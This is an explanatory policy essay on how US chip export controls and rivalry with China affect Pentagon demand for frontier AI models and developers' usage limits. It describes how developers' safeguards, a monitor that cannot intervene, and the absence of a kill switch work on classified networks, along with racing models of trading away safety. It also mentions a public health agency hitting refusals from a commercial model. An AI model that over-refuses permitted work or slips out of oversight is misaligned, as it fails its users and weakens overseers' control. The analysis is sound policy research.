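# How Export Controls and Rivalry with China Shape US Military Demand for Frontier AI

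## Background on chip controls, military purchasing and developers' usage rules

The United States restricts the export of advanced computer chips to China, and its armed forces buy some of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models that American companies make. Officials justify both policies partly by citing competition with China. The companies that build the models set rules for how customers may use them, but since 2025 the US Department of Defense has pressed developers to allow any lawful use. The administration has also called the department the Department of War since September 2025, and "the Pentagon" refers to it under either name.

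### Frontier models and the chips they need

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the list changes every few months. The current ones are large language models, which learn patterns from huge collections of text and produce language, computer code or actions in reply to a request. Such a model can carry out tasks without continual direction once it has access to software tools, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by the US District Court for the Northern District of California in a dispute between the Pentagon and the developer Anthropic. Policy papers often use a wider term, foundation model. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), a Brennan Center for Justice study, applies it to any AI trained on massive datasets to do a range of general tasks.

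Training a model means repeatedly adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until its predictions fit the data. This takes an enormous amount of simple arithmetic, much of which can run in parallel, and graphics processing units (GPUs) are chips that suit this kind of work. No single GPU could finish the job in a useful time, so developers link thousands of them, and the speed at which the chips pass data to one another matters almost as much as the speed of each chip. When Washington restricted two of Nvidia's best GPUs in October 2022, the company made versions for China with the link between chips cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). The Chinese developer DeepSeek used one of those slower versions, the H800, for its language model.

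Running a trained model also takes chips. Answering one request needs far less computing than a training run, but the computing adds up across requests, and a military that wants thousands of analysts or automated agents working at once needs a great many GPUs. A country short of chips can therefore train fewer large models and run fewer copies of them, though DeepSeek's case suggests that it can still do a lot with the chips it has.

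US law calls an item dual-use if it has both civilian applications and military or similar ones. Frontier models and the chips behind them fit that description unusually well, because a model that summarises contracts for a bank can summarise intercepted messages for an intelligence agency with little or no change. AI also differs from older military technology in that commercial companies pay for most of its development and do it for civilian customers, according to *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts* (Bowne, 2023), a doctoral thesis by a lawyer in the US armed forces. The Pentagon did not commission these models and is one large customer among many, buying from companies that already have terms of service.

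### How an export control works

An export control is a rule that requires a government licence before certain goods or technology may leave the country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, is in charge of most such rules for chips. BIS says that relatively few exports of dual-use items need a licence.

The Bureau of Industry and Security sets out a series of checks for exporters. An exporter first establishes whether US rules cover the item, then finds its classification on the Commerce Control List and uses a country chart to see whether that classification needs a licence for the destination. The exporter must also check whether the buyer is on a government list that triggers a separate licence requirement, and how the buyer intends to use the goods. If a requirement applies and no exception fits, the exporter must apply for a licence.

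The strictness of an export control depends on the review policy as much as on the list of controlled items, as the case of Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip, shows. Until January 2026, BIS reviewed applications to sell it to China under a "presumption of denial", which some lawyers regard as effectively a ban. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026), a new rule then moved the H200 and similar chips to case-by-case review, on condition that an independent laboratory in the United States test them first. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) reports that an eligible chip must have a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second and a "total processing performance" below 21,000, a score that multiplies the chip's operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. The H200 still needed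 a licence after the change, but approval became more likely.

The rules also apply outside the United States, and they would not work otherwise, because factories in Taiwan make Nvidia's advanced chips. BIS claims authority over foreign-made goods that contain more than a minimal share of US content, and its foreign direct product rule lets it claim authority over some chips made abroad with US technology, software or equipment. Enforcement is weaker in places because the Entity List, BIS's main list of restricted foreign organisations, covers only the companies and subsidiaries it names, and because an exporter's liability often depends on what it knew about the final use.

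Export controls mainly target chips, but the US government has also restricted access to AI models. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from its two most advanced models, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic shut both models off for every customer to be sure of complying.

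### How the Pentagon buys AI

Ordinary federal purchases follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which supplies standard clauses and a procedure for disputes. For new technology, the Pentagon increasingly prefers "other transaction" agreements, a priority that the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) connects with the drive for an "AI-first" military. These agreements are exempt from many of the usual requirements on advertising, competition and pricing. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), the Pentagon may use them for prototype projects of up to $500 million; above that, its leadership must declare in writing that the work is essential and inform Congress. The Government Accountability Office (2025), which audits federal spending for Congress, says customised terms may attract companies that would otherwise avoid defence work but can also weaken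 oversight of costs.

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed prototype agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic's agreement had a two-year term and a ceiling of $200 million, well below the threshold for notifying Congress. Besides selling software, the companies agreed to inform the department's strategy on frontier AI, according to contract documents reported by The Intercept (2026). The type of agreement used, known as an "other transaction", is not itself a product of the AI race. The Pentagon's yearly count of other transaction actions had already risen from 496 in fiscal year 2017 to 4,391 in fiscal year 2022, partly because of the pandemic.

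A model can also reach the military inside another company's product. Palantir, a data-analysis company, sells the Pentagon the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources and helps commanders choose targets. Anthropic has supplied its model Claude to the military through Palantir's and Amazon's systems. Cloud providers such as Amazon also own the data centres on which models run. When a model reaches the military this way, some of the terms for its use may be in a private agreement between the developer and the contractor, to which the Pentagon is not a party. Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, argues that nobody can judge whether a developer's restrictions are enforceable without knowing which of these structures applies.

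The sums in headlines are usually ceilings, meaning the most the government may order under an agreement, and the government is obliged to order very little. Toh and Ayoub give figures for several agreements. The Pentagon's main cloud contract, signed in 2022 with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, is worth up to $9 billion, of which the department had awarded $1 billion by early 2026. In 2018 the Army agreed to pay Microsoft up to $22 billion for augmented-reality headsets, got no effective prototype, and later handed the contract to another company. Palantir's agreement with the Army allows up to $10 billion over ten years, while the company's revenue from all defence work in fiscal year 2025 was $903 million. Adding up ceilings therefore exaggerates demand, but published awards can understate it because intelligence bodies within the department may keep their AI spending secret.

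The Pentagon separates its networks by the sensitivity of what they carry. It grades cloud systems by "Impact Level". Levels 4 and 5 hold sensitive but unclassified material, and levels 6 and 7 hold classified material. Each step up requires further security approval. Claude was, by public accounts, the first large language model on classified systems. Scientific American reported that it reached them in late 2024 through a Palantir platform. Classified networks run apart from the public internet, so a developer that can monitor and correct its model for ordinary customers may be unable to do so there.

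### Where a developer can set limits

A developer can limit what customers do with a model in three ways: through training, technical safeguards around the model, and the contract. The district court's order describes all three for Claude Gov, the version of Claude for national security users, and they differ greatly from those for the commercial product.

Developers train models to behave in line with certain values, and one result is refusal, in which a model declines to carry out a request. Because this behaviour lies in the model's parameters, it remains whatever network the model runs on. Refusal is also imprecise. A model has little more to go on than the text it is given, and a request to sort through phone records looks much the same whether or not a judge has signed a warrant. Developers can also train a government version to refuse less. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and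 Prevention, the federal public health agency, ran into refusals because it was using the commercial version of Claude instead of the government one.

Technical safeguards are separate programs that monitor requests and answers and can block some of them. On a closed network, they lose most of their ability to enforce a developer's limits. Claude Gov has a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot intervene. Anthropic also cannot read the military's prompts, or change or shut down a model once the customer has it. The company told a federal appeals court that it has no "kill switch", according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). OpenAI describes a different arrangement for its February 2026 agreement with the Pentagon. According to Tillipman, the model runs only in the cloud, OpenAI keeps control of access and monitoring, and its staff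 with security clearances stay involved. If that holds in practice, OpenAI could stop a forbidden use as it happens.

The contract includes the developer's usage policy, the written terms on what customers may not do. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These terms still apply on a closed network, but the court called them "a purely contractual limit" because Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing them and cannot directly see how the military uses the model. Even if a developer learned of a breach, its remedies would be slow. "Other transaction" agreements fall outside the statute that governs ordinary contract disputes, so the parties have only the procedures they wrote into the agreement. The developer's surest way to exert pressure is to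 decline to supply the next model.

The Pentagon objects to models' refusals as well as to contract wording. A commander who depends on a model does not want it to refuse a lawful order mid-operation, and refusals that come from training are hard for outsiders to predict. In a January 2026 memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman reads this as aimed at both contract terms and the models' safeguards and refusals. The memo also required every contract through which the department buys AI services to include an all-lawful-uses clause, which lets the government use a model for anything the law permits.

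### Two causal questions

The United States began tightening chip controls on China in 2018 and went much further in October 2022. The four prototype agreements came in July 2025, followed by Hegseth's memo and the looser H200 rule in January 2026. On 27 February, Hegseth announced that Anthropic, which had refused the clause, was a supply chain risk, a finding that lets the government exclude a supplier from sensitive systems on security grounds. According to Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026), eight other companies agreed in May to put AI on classified networks for "lawful operational use". The district court ruled for Anthropic in August. In September, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a federal appeals court in Washington rejected the company's challenge under a separate statute.

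This history raises the questions of whether rivalry with China and export controls each increase the American military's demand for frontier models, and whether that demand weakens the limits developers set.

Officials' stated reasons for buying AI are the easiest evidence to find and to overrate. Officials choose arguments they expect to persuade, and they might have wanted the same purchases anyway. Toh and Ayoub write that fear of losing an AI arms race is driving the overhaul of military purchasing, and many speeches support this. But Toh and Ayoub also describe other pressures, including lessons from the drone war in Ukraine, the arrival of ChatGPT, and lobbying by companies that stand to profit.

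Timing is not much better evidence of whether chip controls raise military demand. The sweeping controls of October 2022 came only weeks before the release of ChatGPT, so the military's later interest in language models correlates with both. In January 2026 the two policies moved in opposite directions, with Hegseth demanding faster adoption of AI on the 9th and BIS easing the H200 rule on the 15th. That fits poorly with a simple theory in which tighter controls produce more demand, although one week of events is not enough to refute it. The same worry about China may also drive both the controls and the purchases, in which case lifting the controls would not change demand.

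Calling rivalry a cause implies that the Pentagon would have bought less, or later, without it. That can't be tested directly. Internal records showing that a decision depended on China's progress would help support the claim, as would a change in the controls followed by a change in buying that nothing else explains.

The effect on developers' limits is somewhat easier to trace, because negotiations leave documents. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions, and Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two. Because the concession followed a specific demand, it is much stronger evidence of a cause than a policy that loosened in a year of growing military sales. Limits can also weaken with no change of wording, when a model moves from the developer's own cloud, where the developer could monitor a prohibition, to a closed network, where it can only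 trust the customer. The cause is hardest to identify when a company relaxes its public policy with no contract under negotiation, since competitors, investors or a change of mind among its leaders could each explain the decision.

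## Theories of how rivalry raises military demand for AI

### The security dilemma

No world government protects states from one another, so each looks after its own safety. In *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*, Herz (1950) argued that a group that fears attack gathers power to be safe. Its neighbours then feel less safe and prepare for the worst, which gives the first group new cause for fear. This cycle can start even if nobody wants a war. Herz called it the security dilemma, and thought the atomic standoff of his day was only an extreme case.

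Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, explained when the dilemma is severe and when it is mild. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy big enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and any navy that big could also seize German trade and colonies. British leaders saw the German fleet as a threat to Britain, and often overlooked that Germans had reason to fear the British fleet.

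Jervis compares the stag hunt with the prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, all the hunters eat well if they cooperate, and they all prefer that outcome, but a hunter who suspects that someone else will chase a rabbit has reason to do so first. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, so defecting is the only rational choice. Two governments in a stag hunt mainly need to reassure each other, while in a prisoner's dilemma they also need different payoffs or repeated rounds.

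According to Jervis, the security dilemma is driven most by the fear of being exploited, which depends on how great a loss a state thinks it could withstand. He cites the American debate over the hydrogen bomb, in which opponents of a crash programme thought the United States had enough of a margin to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought such a lead would make catastrophe nearly certain. Much of the disagreement about military AI is similar. Someone who thinks a year of Chinese superiority would be unpleasant but survivable will want to buy more slowly than someone who thinks it would decide a war.

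It also matters whether attack is easier than defence and whether defensive weapons can be told apart from offensive ones. If defence is easier and the weapons can be told apart, a state can protect itself without alarming others. Frontier models are hard to classify as offensive or defensive. A model that finds flaws in its owner's software so that engineers can repair them can also find flaws in an adversary's software, so a Chinese official who learns that the Pentagon has bought one cannot tell from the purchase what it is for.

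The security dilemma therefore gives good reason to expect American military demand to rise with Chinese capability, even if neither side plans to attack, but much less reason to expect that demand to be for frontier models rather than missiles or ships.

### Racing models

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) mathematically models a race to build the first powerful AI. Each of n teams has a capability between 0 and a maximum μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

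A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. Against this gain stands the extra risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which comes to ε/n. The two balance at s = μ/(en), and at that point no team gains by changing its mind. (If μ is at least as large as en, every team chooses complete safety.)

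With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, the formula gives a safety level of one half, so the risk of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams, the risk is 80 percent. Halving the enmity between two teams reduces the risk to zero.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that knowing more about teams' capabilities raises the risk in their model. In the two-team example, the risk rises from one half to two thirds, whether each team learns only its own capability or both teams' capabilities. A team that knows it is weak takes chances to catch up, and a leader takes chances when it sees a rival close behind. If this carries over to governments, better intelligence about Chinese progress could increase the pressure to cut corners on safety.

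The model may not carry over well to the Pentagon, because it describes teams that build AI and the Pentagon mostly buys it. It can be stretched to fit if "safety" stands for anything a buyer could give up for speed or capability, such as testing time or a developer's usage limits. The important quantity is then μ, which is high when skimping on safety gains little. For example, a military loses almost nothing from a ban on weapons that attack without a human decision while such weapons do not work, so even a fierce race gives it little reason to fight the ban. A refusal in the middle of an operation would do more harm, so a race gives the military more reason to fight limits that could cause one.

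The model also gives the whole prize to whoever finishes first. Scholars who study how armies take up technology mostly doubt that.

### Adoption and diffusion

In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, Horowitz (2018) uses the aircraft carrier to explain what he calls adoption-capacity theory. The theory holds that how fast a military innovation spreads, and whom it helps, depends on how much money it takes to adopt and how far an organisation must change to use it. The Royal Navy invented the carrier in 1918 and used it to carry spotter planes for its battleships. The American and Japanese navies, which had invested less in battleships, saw that a carrier could be a moving airfield, and they changed naval warfare with it.

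On this account, AI can be easy or hard to adopt. Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that first used algorithms to sort through drone video, threatened nobody's career. The X-47B, a drone that could take off from and land on an aircraft carrier by itself, was more disruptive, and the US military did not fund its production. Horowitz warns that the United States could invent a technology that others use better, as Britain did with the carrier.

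Horowitz leaves open how long a first mover's advantage in AI would last. Commercial technology usually spreads fast because companies everywhere have a reason to copy it, and this would narrow the gap between armies. But if the computing needed for the best algorithms is too expensive for most countries, rich countries would get further ahead. Export controls are meant to create a similar gap by keeping the best chips scarce in China. Horowitz was writing before large language models, about systems that do one task, and he expected training to need most of the computing power.

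Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *Engines of Power*, are more sceptical that commercial technology makes rival militaries more equal. They compare AI with electricity, a general-purpose technology, which keeps improving, has uses nearly everywhere and requires many other changes before it brings its full benefits. Factories had electric dynamos in the 1870s, but the full effect on manufacturing productivity came only in the 1920s, after owners had rearranged their factories around electricity. Militaries also adapted slowly. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about fifteen years to integrate it fully, partly because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority on board.

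Ding and Dafoe argue that general-purpose technologies favour armies backed by a strong civilian industry. Russia was a pioneer of electronic countermeasures in combat in 1904, but it lost the Battle of Tannenberg ten years later largely because it lacked signal communication. One of its two main armies there had only twenty-five telephones. A backward economy or conservative officers cannot fully explain this failure, because Russia kept fairly close to Britain in submarines, which need a narrower set of skills. Ding and Dafoe acknowledge that a single historical case is limited evidence.

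On this view, a licence for a frontier model is of little use by itself. Rivalry might justify a lot of military spending on AI, but most of the money should go into training people, sorting out data and reorganising work.

Ding later extended the argument to whole economies in a book, which he debated with Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025) in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. Drezner objects that it is hard to know in advance which technologies will prove general-purpose, and that no politician plans for effects that take decades. Ding replies that leaders can at least use the theory to learn what to avoid. He thinks the United States is well placed to spread AI through its economy, and that its policymakers are "fixated on preventing cutting-edge innovations from leaking to China". If he is right, chip controls matter less than how widely the United States adopts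 AI.

### How long an advantage lasts

A small formula can bring the race to invent and the race to adopt together. Let L be the technology lead, the time between one country's reaching a level of AI capability and its rival's reaching the same level. Let a be the first country's fielding lag, the time between a model's becoming available and its being in regular military use, and let b be the rival's fielding lag. The first country has the capability in use after a months, and the rival has it after L + b months. The period of military advantage is therefore

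max(0, L + b − a).

As an illustration with invented numbers, take a lead of three months and a rival that needs six months to field a model.

| Technology lead (L) | Rival's fielding lag (b) | Own fielding lag (a) | Period of advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 6 months | 18 months | none |
| 4 months | 6 months | 18 months | none |
| 3 months | 6 months | 1 month | 8 months |
| 4 months | 6 months | 1 month | 9 months |
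| 4 months | 6 months | 2 months | 8 months |

A country that takes 18 months to field its own invention gets no advantage from it, because its rival fields the same capability nine months earlier. Export controls, if they work, lengthen the lead, L, but they would have to add more than nine months to it before this country's armed forces benefited.

Fielding one month sooner would not help the military either, because it needs a large improvement. Controls reduce the improvement it needs by lengthening its lead. With a lead of three months, it must field in under nine months to gain anything, and with a lead of six months, it has up to twelve. A government that already bears the cost of controls therefore has a reason to field faster, because otherwise its military gains nothing from them.

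Once the country fields in less than L + b, a month of extra lead adds as much advantage as a month of faster fielding. The last row of the table gives the same eight months as the third, with a longer lead and slower fielding. A Pentagon content with eight months could use the extra month of lead from the controls for testing. If it wants the longest advantage it can get, it has no reason to slow down, because each month cut from fielding still adds a month of advantage.

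The claim that controls can be worthless depends on the formula giving a value of zero both to being nine months behind and to being level. Generals do not see these positions as equal, and Jervis's account of the fear of exploitation suggests they are right. If months of inferiority count as a loss, gaining a month reduces a nine-month loss to eight, and each month gained has the same value whether the country is behind or ahead.

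Controls may also change the rival's fielding lag, b. Running models takes chips, so a shortage could lengthen the lag, but the rival could also respond to the pressure by cutting its own bureaucracy, which would shorten it. If Ding and Dafoe are right that absorbing such a technology takes many years, both lags are long, and a lead of a few months matters far less than the difference between the two lags.

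### What should happen when controls change

These theories lead to different predictions about American demand, some of them opposite.

| Theory | Controls tighten | Controls loosen |
|---|---|---|
| Security dilemma | Demand rises once China reacts by arming | Demand falls if China is reassured and arms less; it rises if Washington mainly sees a better-equipped rival |
| Racing model, enmity unchanged | Less pressure to cut corners | More pressure to cut corners |
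| Diffusion theory | Little change | Little change |
| Formula, fielding too slow for any advantage | More reward for a large speed-up | Less reward for a large speed-up |
| Formula, positive advantage, fixed target | Less need for speed | More need for speed |
| Formula, positive advantage, no upper target | No change | No change |

The racing model's prediction about export controls is an inference, since Armstrong and colleagues did not consider them. In the version where all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Controls that hold back the second team let the leader take more care. With enmity at 0.5, widening the lead from 0.3 to 0.4 raises safety from 0.6 to 0.8. But controls may also increase enmity. If it rises to 0.8 as the lead widens, safety falls from 0.6 to 0.5.

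Hegseth's memo and the looser H200 rule of January 2026 are consistent with a Pentagon that has a fixed target, but only if the department knew the rule was coming. Diffusion theorists would say the two were largely unrelated.

### Who sets the terms

A buyer that badly wants a particular model is in a weak bargaining position, at least at first. The developer can insist on limits as long as accepting them hurts the Pentagon less than losing the developer would. If it lost the developer, the Pentagon would have to bear the burden of switching to the next-best model, which would also serve it less well.

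Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer's model is worth 100 to the Pentagon, the next-best model is worth 85, and the disruption of switching would take away another 5. Leaving the developer would mean a loss of 20, so the Pentagon should accept limits that reduce the model's value by 10. If a competitor's model improves until it is worth 98, the loss from leaving falls to 7, and the same limits are enough to make the Pentagon leave, even though the developer's model is no worse than before.

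Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, want armed forces to deliberately lower the switching cost. They worry that a supplier can shape military decisions by building restrictions into a model, changing it in an update or being able to withdraw it. They propose a state-owned software layer that converts every model's output into a common format and keeps the rules on use and approval outside the model. Their test for any system is whether the mission could continue if one supplier withdrew. They have not tested the design experimentally, but a lower switching cost would weaken the developer's bargaining position. If the switching cost were 1 instead of 5, the developer in the example could defend limits worth at most 3.

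The same investments would also shorten the fielding lag, because an office that can swap models quickly can also install new ones quickly. If the Pentagon speeds up adoption to stay ahead of China, it therefore weakens its suppliers' bargaining power, even if nobody intends that.

Rivalry makes the Pentagon less patient with limits on how it uses AI, because a limit that gets in the way of an operation does more harm. But it also gives the best developer more power, because settling for the second-best model does more harm too. Which effect is larger probably depends on how close the substitutes are. The eight companies that accepted "lawful operational use" in May 2026 were substitutes in this sense, however hard it was to replace Claude in practice.

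The government can also threaten penalties, and a developer will give up its limits if they matter less to it than the contract plus whatever else the government can take away. A supply chain risk designation adds to that potential loss because it can deprive a company of business far beyond the contract in dispute. Jervis observed that when two states value their relationship, the one that can credibly threaten to end it can exploit the other, as de Gaulle did in the Common Market. He adds that frequent threats may ruin the relationship, which would hurt the Pentagon too. Bowne found that commercial AI firms saw the department as an attractive customer despite its contracting rules, and that they preferred terms they could negotiate. Firms that see a competitor punished over its terms may reconsider working with the department, and most of them have civilian customers to fall back on.

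Developers could strengthen their position by jointly committing to the same limits. If every leading company refused the same uses, the best model free of those limits might be an older one, or an open-weight model that the military could download and run itself. If that model were worth 60, the military would lose 45 by leaving the leading developer, assuming the original switching cost, so the developer could keep limits worth 10 without losing the military's business.

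Such a commitment is hard to sustain because a company that breaks it can win the business of all the others. If each developer prefers shared limits to a bigger contract, they are in a stag hunt, and public terms that everyone can check might be enough to keep them in the agreement. If each would rather have the contract, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and the agreement will probably fail. Failure becomes more likely as the number of capable developers grows, much as extra teams raise the risk in two of the three versions of the racing model.

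### Objections to the race

Talk of an AI race may help start one. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), from the Washington think tank CNAS, points out that both critics and supporters of military AI use the phrase "AI arms race". Researchers warned in 2015 that a global arms race was nearly inevitable if any major power pushed ahead with AI weapons. In 2018 a senior Pentagon official, Michael Griffin, said that there might be an AI arms race but that the United States was not yet in it, by which he meant that it should spend more. Companies that sell AI models also have an interest in the subject. OpenAI's *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026) begins by saying that AI will reshape the balance of power among nations.

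Describing rivalry as a race can also lead officials to overlook options. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memo about building a railway towards the Persian–Afghan border. The memo compared what would happen if Britain built one, if Russia built one and if both did, but not if neither did, and concluded that Britain should build. An official who asks only whether America or China will field AI first similarly overlooks the possibility that neither will. *National Power After AI*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, adds that the image of a race leaves out the accidents and new weaknesses that come with adopting AI, so the side that uses the most AI soonest may not win.

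China is competing whatever Americans call it. Its 2017 national AI strategy refers to building a "first mover advantage", Horowitz reports. A change of vocabulary in Washington would therefore not end the competition, but that does not mean every purchase made in the name of the race is sensible.

Washington may also misread what China wants. In 1949 Secretary of State Dean Acheson told the Senate that only a country planning aggression had cause to fear the NATO treaty. Jervis uses the exchange to show how such misreadings reinforce themselves, because a government sure of its own good intentions takes any objection as proof that the other side is hostile. American officials who regard chip controls as purely defensive could easily interpret Chinese complaints the same way.

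But Jervis gives equal weight to the opposite error, mistaking an aggressive state for an insecure one. British leaders in the 1930s, anxious not to repeat 1914, treated Hitler as an insecure man with limited grievances, and their mistake contributed to the devastation of Europe. There is no general rule for telling which error is more likely in a given case. Inspections help when both sides would cooperate if they trusted each other, but AI is hard to inspect because a government would have to prove that it had no secret data centre training an undisclosed model.

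Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, argue that the stronger side can serve its own interest by holding back. In their scenario, the United States seems about to acquire AI powerful enough to threaten other states' survival, and a rival that believes this might attack first, even at the risk of nuclear war. The rival might do so even if the AI lacked that power or a private company owned it. Chinese military researchers, for example, treated AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, as a sign of American state power. Patell and Guest therefore suggest that Washington make a credible commitment not to use powerful AI to threaten a rival's existence. They note that during the Cold War, the United States sometimes arranged its nuclear forces to promote stability rather than to win a war.

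Patell and Guest acknowledge that such promises are hard to believe. A country that gained overwhelming power might no longer care about its reputation, and its next leaders might want different things. Spending money to show good faith does not solve this, because an aggressive government would gladly pay the same amount to avoid an attack while it waited to gain that power. But they argue that rivals will be unsure whether such power is possible, whether America will get it and whether America would use it, so some reassurance may be enough to persuade them against war.

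They also suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how American models should behave, so that a model would refuse to help destroy another state. This bears on the Pentagon's quarrel with developers, because a military that insists on models without such refusals gives up a way to reassure China. The limits that Anthropic kept would do little to replace it. A ban on mass surveillance of Americans doesn't reassure Beijing, and a ban on autonomous weapons helps only slightly because China can't inspect the contract.

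## The reasons the US government gives for wanting frontier AI

Since at least 2021, American officials have cited competition with other states as a reason for the military to adopt AI faster. They have seldom connected this competition with chip controls. Between 2024 and 2026, two administrations drew opposite conclusions from it about limits on how the military may use AI models.

### The 2021 commission and the chip rule

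The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a panel that advised Congress and the president, urged the United States in March 2021 to move faster on AI. Defense One (2021) reported that the commission's chair, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, believed China was catching up. Another commissioner, Robert Work, warned that the US military could lose its technical advantage within a decade unless it adopted AI and other new technologies faster. NSCAI's *The Final Report* called for the Pentagon to have the foundations for widespread use of AI in place by 2025, and for the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of potential adversaries in microelectronics.

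The commissioners did not want a complete break with China. Klein, in the South China Morning Post, quoted their view that the United States could compete without "severing all technology commerce". The commission's views warrant some caution because cloud and AI companies stood to gain from a larger government market. One member, Safra Catz, was chief executive of Oracle, which sells cloud services to the Pentagon.

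In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the Bureau of Industry and Security justified its October 2022 chip rule by what China could do with advanced chips. It wrote that China had "mobilized vast resources" to modernise its armed forces, partly through military-civil fusion, a policy of turning civilian technology to military use. The bureau also cited weapons of mass destruction and human rights abuses. These reasons are good evidence that rivalry was the official ground for the controls, but they don't cover what American forces would do with advanced chips or why the Pentagon would buy frontier AI.

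### Biden's memorandum and its prohibited uses

The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as NSM-25, covers both chips and military adoption. In it, President Biden warned that the government risked losing ground to "strategic competitors" if it did not act "with responsible speed". He called for the United States to keep developing the most sophisticated AI chips, and he told the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to find ways to buy AI faster. The public text does not mention China or export controls.

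Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, was more direct in a speech to military officers the same day. In *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security* (Sullivan, 2024), he said that a rival that deployed AI faster could gain the advantage even if the United States had the best models, so guarding America's lead was not enough. He compared this to having the best team and losing "because we didn't put it on the field". He later listed limits on competitors' access to advanced chips among the steps the administration had taken to keep the country's lead.

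The formula for the period of advantage rests on the same reasoning. No other official text considered here comes as close to linking chip controls to military demand. Sullivan described the controls and AI adoption as serving the same lead, but he did not claim that the controls made adoption more urgent.

Sullivan also used rivalry as an argument for safeguards. He said people are slow to adopt systems they do not trust, so testing and accountability would speed up military use. His only historical evidence was that safety standards had let early trains run faster.

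The safeguards were in a companion document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), which barred security agencies from some uses of AI. Agencies could not use AI to track people solely because they exercised constitutional rights, to infer a person's religion or politics from biometric data alone, or to make the final decision on an asylum claim. They could use it to estimate civilian casualties before a strike only with rigorous testing and trained human oversight. They had to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Agencies could use AI for other sensitive purposes, such as identifying people in real time by biometrics alone for military action, if they first assessed the risks and tested the system in realistic conditions.

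These limits were narrower than the two that Anthropic later defended. The White House did not include a general ban on mass domestic surveillance, and it left autonomous weapons to an existing Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09. The framework was also only an instruction within the executive branch, so the next president could withdraw it without Congress.

President Trump changed the stated goal from responsible leadership to dominance. His Executive Order 14179 of January 2025 makes it policy to "sustain and enhance" American dominance in AI to promote "human flourishing, economic competitiveness, and national security". His AI Action Plan of July 2025 covers chip control enforcement and the Pentagon's adoption of AI, but in separate parts.

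### Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026

On 9 January 2026, Hegseth sent the Pentagon's senior leaders a memorandum with orders for pursuing the goal of dominance (Department of War, 2026). He told the department to become an "AI-first" fighting force and described military AI as a race "fueled by the accelerating pace of commercial AI innovation" in America's own private sector. He referred to "adversaries" and "the enemy" without identifying them, and he did not mention China or export controls.

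Hegseth wanted the department to invest where he thought the United States already had an edge. He listed computing, model development, entrepreneurs, capital markets and data from two decades of military operations. He also wanted the armed forces to benefit from the hundreds of billions of dollars that companies were putting into AI. This is a reason for even a military that is comfortably ahead to buy frontier models, because American companies are especially good at making them. Chip controls help to preserve the advantage in computing, but Hegseth did not make that connection.

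Hegseth ordered seven "pace-setting projects", each with a single leader and monthly progress reports. Three are about fighting. Swarm Forge pairs elite units with technology developers to try out new ways of fighting with and against AI. Agent Network develops AI agents for battle management, from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike, and Ender's Foundry builds simulations. Two are about intelligence. Open Arsenal is supposed to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years", and Project Grant is supposed to make deterrence more dynamic, though Hegseth's one-sentence description doesn't make clear how. Of the remaining two, GenAI.mil would give leading models to three million civilian and military staff, and Enterprise Agents would use AI agents to change how offices work. The first demonstrations were due within six months.

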